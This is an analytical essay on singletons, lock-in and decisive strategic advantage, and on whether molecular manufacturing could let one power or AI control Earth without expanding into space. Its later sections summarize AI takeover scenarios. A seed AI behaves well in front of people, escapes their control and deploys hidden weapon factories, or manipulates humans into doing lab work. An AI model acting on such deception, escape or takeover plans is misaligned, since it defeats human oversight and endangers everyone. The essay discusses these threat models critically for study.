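# Singletons, and whether a superintelligence must expand beyond Earth to lock in control

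## What a singleton is

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level and nobody is in a position to overthrow it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in the early 2000s. It is now a standard term in debates about advanced artificial intelligence, where many people worry that one AI system, or the people in command of one, could come to control the world. People in these debates often picture the winner going on to settle the solar system and then the galaxy. An agency that controlled Earth might well want to expand into space, but it is less clear that it would have to do so to keep its control.

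### Bostrom's definition

In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowed the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In the essay, he wrote up informal remarks on the idea that he had published in 2002. The journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* printed it in 2006.

He lists two powers that such an agency would have. The first is the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. The second is effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Both are abilities, so an agency that could tax everyone but never does still has the second power.

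The essay also specifies how far a singleton's supremacy must extend. Bostrom says that many singletons could exist in the universe at once, as long as they are too far apart for causal contact. He adds that a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if alien civilizations, or space colonies independent of it, are within reach. Later summaries tend to omit these two sentences. Neither *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, nor the corresponding entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, includes them.

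By this definition, a singleton must have no rivals, but it need not control any territory beyond Earth. If a single government rules Earth, nobody has ever settled another planet, and there are no known aliens nearby, that government qualifies. By contrast, a government that rules Earth and a thousand other worlds does not qualify if a neighboring settlement runs its own affairs and the government cannot subdue it.

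Expansion, meaning the building of self-sustaining settlements or industry beyond Earth, may still be the only practical way to keep rivals away, since a singleton that filled every place where a competitor might grow would have no competitors. Whether it is depends on rockets, growth rates and distances, not on the definition of a singleton. Satellites and interceptors that Earth builds, launches and replaces don't count as expansion in this sense. A singleton might therefore rely heavily on orbital surveillance, and even shoot down other people's launches, without anyone living or manufacturing anything off the planet.

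Bostrom does not say exactly what "independent" and "within reach" mean. The sensible reading is that a colony is independent when the government on Earth cannot overrule it. On a more literal reading, a Mars settlement of two hundred people who elect their own council and pay no taxes to Earth would be independent, and there would be no singleton even if Earth could subdue the settlement in a month. That seems wrong, because Earth's government could still prevent any threat the settlers posed, and a singleton may leave its subjects as much self-rule as it likes. A colony is within reach when it and Earth can affect each other enough for one to threaten or constrain the other. Bostrom's remark about causal contact marks the outer limit of reach, since two powers that can never exchange a signal cannot be rivals.

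### Which cases count

Bostrom's examples of what could be a singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. The form of government doesn't matter as long as the government has the two powers, which many imaginable world republics would lack. If the member states kept their own armies and could leave when they pleased, the republic would be an alliance with a parliament rather than a singleton.

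Another of his examples is a superintelligence. Andy Fitch, interviewing Bostrom in *Letter from Utopia*, uses a definition of superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. The word now nearly always refers to an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, but Bostrom's wording also covers what he calls a transcending upload, a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent. Either kind of mind would be a singleton if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans.

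A superintelligence of this sort might be very hard to notice. Bostrom imagines one that subtly enforces background conditions, guaranteeing security and perhaps a few other minimal functions of government, while daily life goes on as though it were not there. It would still be a singleton because it has the necessary powers, even if it seldom uses them, so people could live under one while believing that they live in a world of sovereign states. At the other extreme, according to LessWrong's entry, a singleton need not support a civilization at all and might destroy the one it found on coming to power, so a machine alone on a dead Earth would meet the definition just as a world parliament does.

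A superintelligence could form a singleton without eliminating every other one. Bostrom says a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does. Two commenters debated this under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. SteveG argued that small AI systems could survive unobtrusively in niches for tens of thousands of years, and that clearing them out of the world's matter could be quite an involved process. Sebastian Hagen replied that the leading system need not be the only one, as long as it monitors the others and predictably limits how much power they can acquire. Hagen's view fits Bostrom's definition, but SteveG's point remains a practical worry, because the leading system can only limit the power of systems it can detect.

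Two of Bostrom's cases have no ruler. In one, a self-enforcing moral code spreads across the world. It requires followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough agents follow it and monitoring and enforcement are workable, holdouts do better by joining, so the code becomes universal. Bostrom calls the result a singleton if the code is also prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behavior across world society. This last condition excludes many codes, such as a universal rule against theft, which would leave everyone pursuing separate ends rather than acting as one agency.

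The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes an early version of this idea, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's 1713 proposal for a perpetual alliance of the princes of Europe. A permanent congress would settle their disputes, and if any member defied it, all the others would take up arms against that member at common expense. Bostrom's code has no congress, but its enforcement works in the same way. Both arrangements hold only while the followers together are stronger than the strongest likely defector and actually join the fight.

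The other case without a ruler is convergence, in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures might come to accept fundamentally the same values. Bostrom treats the shared values, together with everyone who holds them, as one "agency" in a broad sense. According to the EA Forum's entry, the general requirement is that a singleton behave roughly like a coherent agent. Convergence is the most strained of the examples because agreement about ends does not by itself stop anyone who later comes to disagree, so it is unclear that the first power is present. If the convergence is as strong as Bostrom supposes, the power is more or less present, because any newcomer advanced enough to be dangerous would have converged too. In such a world, even a distant, self-sufficient independent colony would not be a rival, because it would already be part of the singleton.

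A hegemon facing nuclear rivals is clearly not a singleton. Even if a state has most of the world's wealth and the best army in every region, it lacks the first power if one weaker opponent can still destroy its cities, because it cannot prevent a threat to its own existence. Whether advanced AI could change this is disputed. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debates whether artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general abilities of a human mind, would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or would mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. The hegemon could become a singleton if the technology let it disarm every other state, but singletons would be harder to form if the technology spread the means of destruction.

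The last case, which involves the clause about space, is a world state with a base on Mars that depends on Earth for food, spare parts and fresh crew. The state is a singleton, because if the crew declared independence, Earth could force them to give in by canceling the next supply ship. If the base later grows its own food, makes its own machines and raises its own children, the state is still a singleton, with a larger domain, as long as the base obeys Earth or Earth could compel it to. But if the base breaks away and Earth can neither retake nor contain it, the singleton is gone, even though Earth's government still rules the whole planet. Whether such a base could outgrow or endanger Earth is a separate and harder question.

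### World government, decisive advantage, takeover and lock-in

People most often confuse the singleton with world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as all humankind united under one common political authority. Bostrom calls world government only one type of singleton among many, since a singleton could also be a hidden machine or a moral code, neither of which is a government in the ordinary sense. Some world governments would not be singletons, such as one that had lost control of Mars. Another example is the feeble world state that Kant feared, whose laws lose their force as its range increases, until a "soulless despotism" lapses into anarchy. Such a government would have universal jurisdiction on paper but could not put down a serious revolt.

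A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Its holder might use it to set up a singleton, which is an arrangement of power, but may choose not to. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the size of the lead is relative to everyone else's position, so a technology that could have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be of little use for that now. The entry also says that domination requires much more than the power to destroy, and suggests that it may require being invulnerable to any existing or future attack.

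The usual historical illustration is the American nuclear monopoly. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* presents the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, as a chance to create a singleton that Washington could in theory have taken but did not. If so, the United States had a decisive strategic advantage without becoming a singleton. Commenters on Grace's post doubted that the advantage was decisive. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942 and recovered anyway, so the destruction of a few cities would hardly have crippled it. Another thought that domination would have been very hard to keep. These are guesses about what would have happened, but they fit the stricter standard, because being able to destroy cities is not the same as being able to run the world afterwards.

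The same post distinguishes the advantage from capability. Grace observes that copies of one AI program might together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different owners across society might control the copies. There would then be no single agency for the superhuman system to put in charge.

Grace, summarizing Bostrom's chapter, writes that for various reasons a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely to use it than a human group would. One reason that came up in the discussion is risk aversion. A government offered an even chance of world hegemony or its own destruction would probably refuse, while a machine that lacked such caution, and whose goals didn't weigh against gambling, might accept.

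A takeover occurs when an agent gains effective control of the world against the will of those who held it. A singleton could also arise without one, through a treaty or a slow convergence of values. A takeover does not have to come from an agent with a decisive advantage of its own. In the same discussion, JoshuaFox offered Cortés and Pizarro as smaller-scale examples of decisive advantage, since each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men and superior technology. Others objected that these victories owed much to disease, hostage-taking and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, accepted the point about allies but replied that an AI would look for allies too. Its takeover might resemble a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. If he is right, an AI could take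 over with a lead much smaller than it would need to dominate the world by force.

Lock-in is a state in which a ruling agency or its goals will very probably persist for a very long time. Formation Research, an organization that studies the subject, compares several definitions in *What is lock in*. William MacAskill defines lock-in as an ideology or value system taking control of the world, or part of it, and persisting for an extremely long time. Lukas Finnveden counts any property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Formation Research's own definition is close to Finnveden's but specifies an interval. It counts a feature as locked in if it stays constant, within some margin of error, from a time *t*₁ to a much later time *t*₂. The Great Pyramid is a lock-in by that standard. The margin of error allows for small changes that leave a regime or a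 pyramid recognizably the same.

The physicist Jess Riedel writes that if an AI singleton has values that do not change over time, those values are locked in, and that the lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originated on Earth. The first condition matters because a singleton's values can change. A democratic world republic could remain supreme for ten thousand years and reverse its policies every decade, in which case its supremacy would be locked in but its goals would not. Lock-in is also possible without a singleton. The philosopher Toby Ord describes an undesired dystopia, in which nobody wants the world they have but the structure of society makes it almost impossible to coordinate on changing it. That world has no singleton because it lacks an agency at the top that can solve coordination problems.

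Later usage has drifted from Bostrom's original definition by treating a singleton as permanent. Bostrom writes only that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", provided that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop enough to let it prevent internal challenges from emerging. Some popular summaries now build permanence into the definition, saying that a singleton *permanently* prevents threats to its supremacy. An agency able to prevent any threat could still lose that ability. A world republic might vote to dissolve itself, and a machine might split into factions or decay. It is better to keep permanence out of the definition, because otherwise the question of whether an Earthbound singleton could last becomes a dispute about whether to call it a singleton. Bostrom's condition also covers only challenges from within, so stability against outside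 challengers, which is where space matters, needs a separate argument.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls it an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not. The hypothesis covers intelligent life from Earth wherever it lives, so independent colonies would count against it even if Earth had a single government.

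His first reason is historical. People have lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation-states, and now also under multinational organizations, regional alliances and international institutions. If this trend continues, it leads to a single top level of organization.

This trend is modest evidence that a singleton will form. Empires have broken up as well as formed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a continuing argument over whether the movement toward a world state is inevitable or reversible. Hobbes gave a reason in 1651 to expect the trend to stop short of a world state. Individuals without a government are so miserable that they will give up their liberty for protection, but states without a government above them are less badly off, because each can protect the industry of its own subjects. States therefore have less reason to unite than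 individuals did. Kant, by contrast, called a federation of peoples the inevitable outcome of history in 1784, though a federation of free states would not have the powers of a singleton.

The second reason is technology. Bostrom says that improved surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, communication technologies and artificial intelligence might make a singleton easier to create. But greater use of cryptography, as more of life and the economy moves into cyberspace, may make it harder to form singletons that rely on strong central control. He is right to limit the point to those singletons, because encryption can hide messages from a secret police but would not stop values from converging.

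A singleton could also arise suddenly, if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical construction of things by placing atoms and molecules precisely. The agency could then stop others from catching up, above all in the technologies essential to its security. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's post, thinks this is unlikely to start from a small group. He argues that new technologies normally spread because their inventors gain more by selling them than by hoarding them, and that a small group with a better tool still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he allows is conceivable. His objection is much weaker for a large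 state or a coalition, which starts with a sizable share of the world's resources and so needs a far smaller jump.

A singleton could form gradually by consent. If only a singleton can solve certain dangerous problems, and those problems become more obvious over time, broad support for one could build. A catastrophe might speed this up. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations, the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, each arose directly from a world war. He also grants that if creating a singleton would do more harm than good, people who recognize this might resist and make one less likely to form.

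### Advantages and dangers

On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, situations in which everyone would be better off if all acted together but no one can make the others do so. He lists four that may matter especially for the future. One is arms races, which are costly even without a war and could end in extinction if they produced powerful enough weapons. Another is extreme inequality, where a state, an elite group or a single person gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Bostrom acknowledges that this scenario might itself create a singleton, but argues that one set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. A third is evolutionary pathways that lead to dreadful outcomes, which a singleton could close off by changing which kinds of agents reproduce fastest.

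The remaining problem is a race to colonize space. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton, competing colonists would burn up the resources of the cosmos to stay ahead of one another. One of the original arguments for a singleton, then, is that it could restrain expansion. The argument doesn't require a singleton to stay on Earth, and without rivals it might expand slowly. But it does show that Bostrom treated supremacy and expansion as separate from the start.

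The first danger is that a singleton could be bad, which would harm the whole civilization rather than one state within it. There would also be no other societies to limit the damage, as there are in a divided world. A state that ruins its economy today may fall behind its competitors, or its neighbors may invade or intervene. Some of its people can emigrate. Inventions made elsewhere eventually reach it, and the example of more successful societies can inspire reform or revolution.

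The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* makes a similar complaint, arguing that a world government must trample some of the world's diversity to impose uniform policies, and that there was no point in founding it if it doesn't. The second claim is too strong, because there would be good reason to found a singleton that prevented nuclear war and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an internal ecology of different societies to reduce the hazard. That would restore the examples and perhaps some of the competition, but not the outside power that can intervene when the top level is itself the problem.

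Bostrom says that bureaucracy would be another drawback of some types of singleton, and that how serious it was would depend on the singleton's structure and the technology. He warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of large human organizations, such as rigidity, lack of imagination and a tendency to expand their own powers. If some singletons would not seek more power over their own subjects, it is not obvious that every singleton would seek more territory.

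The transition to a singleton could be the worst part. Rousseau said that only a revolution could establish Saint-Pierre's federation, and that the federation might do more harm in the moment than it would prevent for ages. Bostrom raises the same worry about any group that tries to create a singleton by force while its opponents still have significant power, and adds that trying to prevent one can also be costly and risky. Zweibelson (2023), a strategist at the U.S. Space Command, describes a "singleton paradox" for AI, in which a singleton could either free humanity from war or set off a catastrophic war between those who have a working one and those still trying to build theirs. How bad that war would be depends largely on how far ahead the leader is when it acts and whether its rivals have the time and means to strike back.

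## Taking control of one planet with molecular manufacturing

Molecular manufacturing is the basis of the oldest detailed account of how one power could get so far ahead that its rivals had no time to strike back. It is a form of molecular nanotechnology in which the machines that place the atoms can also build copies of themselves. Nobody has built such a machine, but some advocates of the technology think that whoever did so first could go from one small factory to control of the Earth within weeks, using only materials found on Earth.

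### Machines that build machines

The engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea of molecular manufacturing to a wide public in a 1986 book. Its updated edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2023), starts from the observation that the same atoms can make up strawberries or smoke, depending on their arrangement. All technology arranges atoms, and Drexler thinks that even spacecraft and computers are made by primitive methods. Casting, milling and mixing chemicals move enormous numbers of atoms without controlling where any single one ends up.

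Drexler proposed building objects with assemblers, molecular machines that work somewhat like robot arms. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the object until the two bonded. If the reaction needed energy, the assembler would supply it by pushing. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call this mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules instead drift in solution and react when they happen to meet. Drexler wrote that assemblers could not build everything that could exist, and Freitas and Merkle correct the common misreading that he claimed they could make anything.

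Since an assembler is itself an arrangement of atoms, a suitable set of assemblers could build another set. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler estimated how long this would take. A replicator, including its arms and a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. If it placed a million atoms per second, it would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions. Because the copies would also make copies, the population would double every 1,000 seconds and reach about 69 billion after ten hours, whereas a single replicator working alone would make 36 copies in that time.

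The doubling would stop when raw material or energy ran out, and perhaps sooner. Freitas and Merkle note that a real replicator would probably wear out or be damaged after some number of copies, and that its owner might move it to other work once there were enough of them. Anyone seeking power would want to make that change, because replicators are only militarily useful once they stop copying themselves and start making other things.

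### The argument for control

Drexler thought that the first group to achieve molecular manufacturing, which he called the leading force, might be able to govern the world as well as destroy it. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but are of little use for policing one, while large numbers of tiny machines could watch people and disarm them. If so, the leading force would have a means of policing other countries, which the United States lacked during its nuclear monopoly.

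In the late 1990s, the physicist Mark Gubrud described a military buildup using molecular manufacturing in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Replicators that copy themselves in perhaps fifteen minutes would multiply for a few hours until they had used up the available resources, then build a second set of machines to make the weapons. The whole buildup might take a day. Each generation of delay at the start would put a rival at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in forces, and Gubrud thinks an advantage of only a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike.

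By this reckoning, a rival that started six hours late would be 24 generations behind, and the leader would outnumber it by nearly 17 million to one. But Gubrud expects the race to slow down once each side begins to exhaust its matter and energy, and the late starter would then grow to whatever size its own territory can support. The leader's overwhelming advantage would therefore last about as long as its head start, and the leader would have to act within that time.

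The argument as a whole has five premises:

1. Machines that place molecules precisely are physically possible, and some of them could copy themselves.
2. Their doubling time would be short enough to turn a small stock into one that covers the planet before anyone could react.
3. Their products would let the owner watch and disarm everyone else, including states with nuclear weapons.
4. One agent would get there well ahead of the others.
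5. That agent would use its lead, and would then stop anyone else from building the same machines.

If all five hold, and no independent colony or alien civilization is already within reach, the agent becomes a singleton. None of the five requires it to leave Earth.

Later writers replaced the leading state with an AI system. Yudkowsky (2007), in a draft chapter for the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, so that it gets about 19,500 years of thought in a week. Such a mind would find human hands and factories very slow. Yudkowsky argued that it would look for "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world at large scale and at its own speed. Molecular machines would suit it because their basic operations are fast and because atoms are a ready supply of precise parts. In his scenario, the AI designs proteins,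 gets people to do the first laboratory work, and uses simple protein machines to make better ones. He guessed that this would take about a week from the time it learned to predict how proteins fold, and he acknowledged that he was making the scenario up.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides the same idea into phases, which are summarized in *Superintelligence 8*, the next post in Grace's reading group. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly helpful in improving itself. At some point it does most of the improving, and its abilities increase rapidly. It then prepares covertly by working out a robust long-term plan, behaving well in front of people and escaping their control if it needs to. Finally, it carries out the plan openly. In Bostrom's example of this last phase, tiny factories, scattered in advance too thinly for anyone to notice, all produce weapons at once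 from every square meter of the globe.

Bostrom's scenario assumes that the AI starts with an enormous lead. He lists "superpowers" such as strategy, hacking and technology research, and an AI has one of these only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization in that area. It is not very surprising that an AI better at research than everyone else put together would win, but it is doubtful whether any AI would get that far ahead of its competitors.

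Recent versions of the scenario rely less on nanotechnology. In Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an engineered disease does the first great damage, and molecular machines come later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, lists rapidly self-replicating microorganisms or small machines among the likely features of a takeover in *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, along with manipulation and covert action. MIRI expects a superintelligence to go well beyond biology, but argues that abilities on the level of existing biology would be "already sufficient" to displace humans rapidly, since algae are already solar-powered factories that can double in less than a day.

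This makes the argument easier to defend, because algae already exist, but it also changes the conclusion somewhat. Biology might be enough for an AI to kill everyone, which would leave it with no human rivals. An agency that meant to rule a living population for a long time would need to monitor people and be able to stop them. Self-copying cells don't do that by themselves, so the case for precise, programmable machines still matters for this kind of singleton.

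### Whether anyone could build them

Living cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves. The dispute is about whether much harder and more versatile machines of the kind Drexler proposed could do so too. Chemists and journalists were skeptical early on. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) referred to a "cult of Nanotechnology" and described Drexler's assemblers as built from gears with single atoms for teeth.

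Drexler answered in 1992 with a technical book, *Nanosystems*, with chapters on positional uncertainty, errors and damage, energy dissipation, and mechanosynthesis. Positional uncertainty matters because heat makes everything at this scale jitter, and an arm that wanders by the width of an atom may attach its load in the wrong place. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) cites Drexler's result that a tiny force sensor that misreads 0.2 percent of the time near room temperature would misread 3 percent of the time at 500 kelvin and 16 percent at 1,000. The machines could therefore work fairly reliably if they stayed cool, but working very fast would heat them and cause more mistakes.

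The best-known opponent was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. *Scientific American* published articles by Smalley and Drexler in September 2001. In *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2001) predicted that tiny robots would revolutionize manufacturing. Smalley replied that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, that so many would not fit, and that the atoms would stick to them anyway. He called these the fat fingers and sticky fingers problems.

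Drexler responded that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's machines for making proteins, bring molecules together in the right position without gripping every atom. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley accepted the comparison but objected that enzymes work in water, and chemistry in water cannot make most of the hard materials Drexler wanted. He added that without water or something like it, pushing two molecules together does not guarantee the intended reaction. Drexler replied that his machines would position molecules mechanically in a dry, controlled space, where the chemistry is different.

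Drexler had the better of the argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's point about chemistry is harder to dismiss, because someone would have to identify thousands of specific reactions that work, each reliable enough to repeat billions of times. A US National Research Council panel that reviewed the matter in 2006 concluded that nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed that such systems might attain, and called for experiments. The calculations in *Nanosystems* are a good reason to take the idea seriously, but they don't show that a complete replicator would work.

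Experimenters can already place single atoms. Around 1990, IBM researchers spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms, using the needle of a scanning tunneling microscope. Other groups now use the same kind of instrument to position phosphorus atoms in silicon for quantum computers, and the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an eleven-qubit processor of this type in 2025. But the microscopes are large, work slowly in a very good vacuum, and cannot make another microscope. No one has publicly shown a machine that builds its own parts by mechanosynthesis, let alone one that assembles them into a copy of itself.

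In 2023, the physicist who blogs as titotal looked for research on "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase Yudkowsky had used for microscopic replicators made of diamond-like material. The blogger found that scientists did not use the phrase, that the relevant field was small and consisted mostly of computer modeling, and that attempts to build diamond structures with a microscope tip had made little progress. This is a strong objection to the view that such machines are close, but a weaker one to the claim that they are possible, because a field with few people and little money would look much the same whether or not its goal was achievable.

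Yudkowsky's scenario assumes that an AI could make up for the missing research by thinking. This assumption also faces a serious obstacle, because the computation needed for an exact quantum calculation grows explosively with the number of electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations, which are often good but sometimes fail in ways that only an experiment reveals. A defender can reply that an engineer only needs to find some designs that are easy to predict and leave wide margins for error, as people do with bridges. A better designer would also learn more from each test, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to run experiments in the physical world as well as in simulation.

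Protein folding is the first step in Yudkowsky's story, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program now predicts the shapes of many proteins very well. But it was trained on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and no such collection exists for mechanosynthesis. A very capable AI would probably need far fewer experiments than human researchers do, but nothing in the published argument shows that it would need almost none. If the development took years, the AI would have to hide a laboratory program for all that time or have a government on its side.

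### A sensor for every square meter

Suppose someone has a working replicator and wants to put a one-milligram sensor on every square meter of the Earth, land and sea. The surface area is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square meters, so the sensors would weigh 5.1 × 10⁸ kilograms, or 510,000 tonnes, which one of the largest oil tankers ever built could have carried. This calculation is only an illustration and comes from no published source.

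If the owner starts with a stock *M*₀ of self-copying machinery and needs a stock *M*, and the doubling time is *τ*, the buildup takes

*T* = *τ* × log₂(*M*/*M*₀).

Growing from one kilogram to 5.1 × 10⁸ kilograms takes 29 doublings, since log₂(5.1 × 10⁸) is about 28.9. (For simplicity, the last batch counts as sensors instead of machinery.) The starting amount hardly matters. Starting from a single gram would take ten more doublings, and even starting from one replicator of the size Freitas considers, about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, would take 88 in all.

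The doubling time matters a great deal. The power figures below assume making a kilogram of product uses 100 megajoules, a figure Freitas takes from Drexler as typical for designs that make no special effort to save energy.

| Doubling time | Time for 29 doublings | Power needed during the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 48 minutes | 255 terawatts |
| 1,000 seconds | 8 hours | 26 terawatts |
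| 1 day | 29 days | 300 gigawatts |
| 30 days | 2.4 years | 10 gigawatts |
| 1 year | 29 years | 0.8 gigawatts |

With Drexler's doubling time of 1,000 seconds, the last doubling would take 26 terawatts, more than the 20 or so that humanity currently uses. No single factory could draw that much, since even perfectly efficient solar collectors would have to cover an area about the size of Greece. The machines would need to spread out as they multiplied, so that each drew its energy locally. Spread evenly over the globe, 26 terawatts is only 0.05 watts per square meter, about as much as the heat that flows up from the Earth's interior. With a doubling time of a month, ten large power stations, at about one gigawatt each, would be enough, but the project would take more than two years, and rivals would have ample time to notice.

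Other bottlenecks would slow the fastest cases. Freitas estimates that small machines drifting on the wind at ten meters per second would need about a month to reach the whole planet from one release site, but only six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites. He also finds that living matter contains little of some elements these designs need. The worst shortage is of sulfur, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower. That would stretch a 1,000-second doubling time to more than eleven hours and the whole buildup to two weeks.

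None of this needs anything from space except sunlight. By Freitas's figures, the sensors would weigh about a millionth as much as the carbon in the atmosphere, and making them would take as much energy as the Sun delivers to the Earth's surface in about a third of a second. Asteroid mines and orbital factories would only add delay. Gubrud similarly argues that most countries have enough natural resources for an arsenal many times larger than any that has ever existed.

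Controlling a planet takes more than covering it with sensors. A sensor on the ground cannot see into a mine or the deep ocean, and it may not see into a house. The sensors would also need power and a way to send reports, and the owner would need machines that could act on those reports. But if the full system weighed a thousand times more than the sensors, building it would take only ten more doublings. At one day per doubling, the owner would have everything in 39 days instead of 29. So the third premise, that the products would be enough to disarm everyone, depends much more on what the machines could do than on how many the owner could build.

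### Heat and early warning

Freitas wrote his paper about a different danger, usually called gray goo, in which escaped replicators turn living things into more replicators until nothing is left. He preferred the term "global ecophagy". Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing list post, complained about the paper's opaque title but thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers into a debate that had too often been about generalities.

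The numbers look alarming at first. Freitas puts the mass of all life at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If one replicator and its descendants each took 100 seconds to copy themselves, and nothing else held them back, they would convert the biosphere in a little over two hours. Heat, however, would hold them back. The Earth can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the amount that it radiates depends on its temperature. Extra power therefore makes the surface hotter until radiation balances it:

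*P*(replicators) + *P*(sunlight) = 4π*R*²*εσT*⁴,

where *R* is the Earth's radius, *ε* describes how well the surface radiates, *σ* is a physical constant and *T* is the temperature. Somewhere above the boiling point of water the replicators would start to ruin their own food supply. To keep the average temperature at 300 kelvin (27°C), they would have to take nearly four months over the last doubling alone. If they kept the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas considered close to the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring, the whole process would take around 20 months.

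This is good evidence against nanomachines consuming the biosphere overnight, but much weaker evidence against a quick takeover, which doesn't require converting the biosphere. In Freitas's example with 300 kelvin and 100-second copying, heat begins to limit growth when the replicators together weigh 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms. The sensors in the calculation above weigh about one percent of that, so they would be finished before heat became a planetary problem.

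Detection might come sooner than overheating. Freitas considers replicators that grow on the seabed, copying themselves every 1,000 seconds. He calculates that anyone monitoring the seabed could measure the warming of the water above them once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes worldwide. If a similar threshold applied to the sensors, they would be detected fewer than five doublings before growth ended. With a doubling time of one day, governments would have four or five days to respond. With Drexler's figure, they would have less than 80 minutes. Early warning would help very little against an opponent that grows this fast, unless automatic defenses were already in place.

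The mailing-list thread, which Lorrey (2000) joined the next day, also contained a sensible objection to the 20-month scenario. Goo will become visible sooner or later, so growing slowly to stay hidden makes little sense, and a faster, hotter version is more plausible. A would-be ruler could instead grow its replicators slowly while they are few and their heat is lost in the background, then do the last few doublings as fast as possible.

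The heat limit also depends on how much energy the machines waste. Drexler thought they might in theory waste only about 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth of the usual figure, which would loosen every heat-based limit a thousandfold. Freitas replied that no known design could do this, and that early molecular machines were unlikely to be much more efficient than enzymes.

### Defenses and a clear lead

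Freitas thought that constant monitoring would catch every type of outbreak he examined, and that molecular machines of comparable sophistication could deal with them. Freitas and Merkle later repeated that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. They opposed a ban on research because they expected that it would fail and would mostly hold back responsible groups working on defenses. The computer scientist Bill Joy had objected in 2000 that a worldwide nanotechnological shield would itself be too dangerous to deploy.

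Yudkowsky doubted that defenses would come in time. Guns appeared centuries before bulletproof vests, and no shield can yet deflect a nuclear explosion. The defenses Freitas had in mind need technology about as good as the attacker's. They might work well if several powers have molecular manufacturing, but they would not protect a country without it from one that has it. Their usefulness therefore depends largely on whether there is a single clear leader.

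Gubrud's analysis of fast buildups supports much of the case that one power could take control of the planet with molecular manufacturing, but he thought no country would get a long lead. Research on the steps toward assemblers was already under way around the world. He expected a race to begin once the goal looked about five years away, with the United States, Japan and Europe in front and Russia, China, India and Israel among those joining in. Getting there early would be disproportionately expensive, so even an all-out national program would gain a lead of a few years at most. The resulting industry would probably emerge in several countries at once.

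Nuclear weapons are his other reason. He accepted that a sufficiently advanced power might one day disarm a nuclear state, with masses of small interceptors, deep shelters for its own people and insect-sized machines that quietly disabled the other side's missiles. But a state that saw this coming would respond, and Gubrud estimated that countries such as China or India could each build tens of thousands of nuclear explosives in a decade or so. The world has made about 125,000 since 1945. The small machines might also be especially vulnerable to radiation. And he doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal, or that a democracy would start a war against a big country that had not provoked it.

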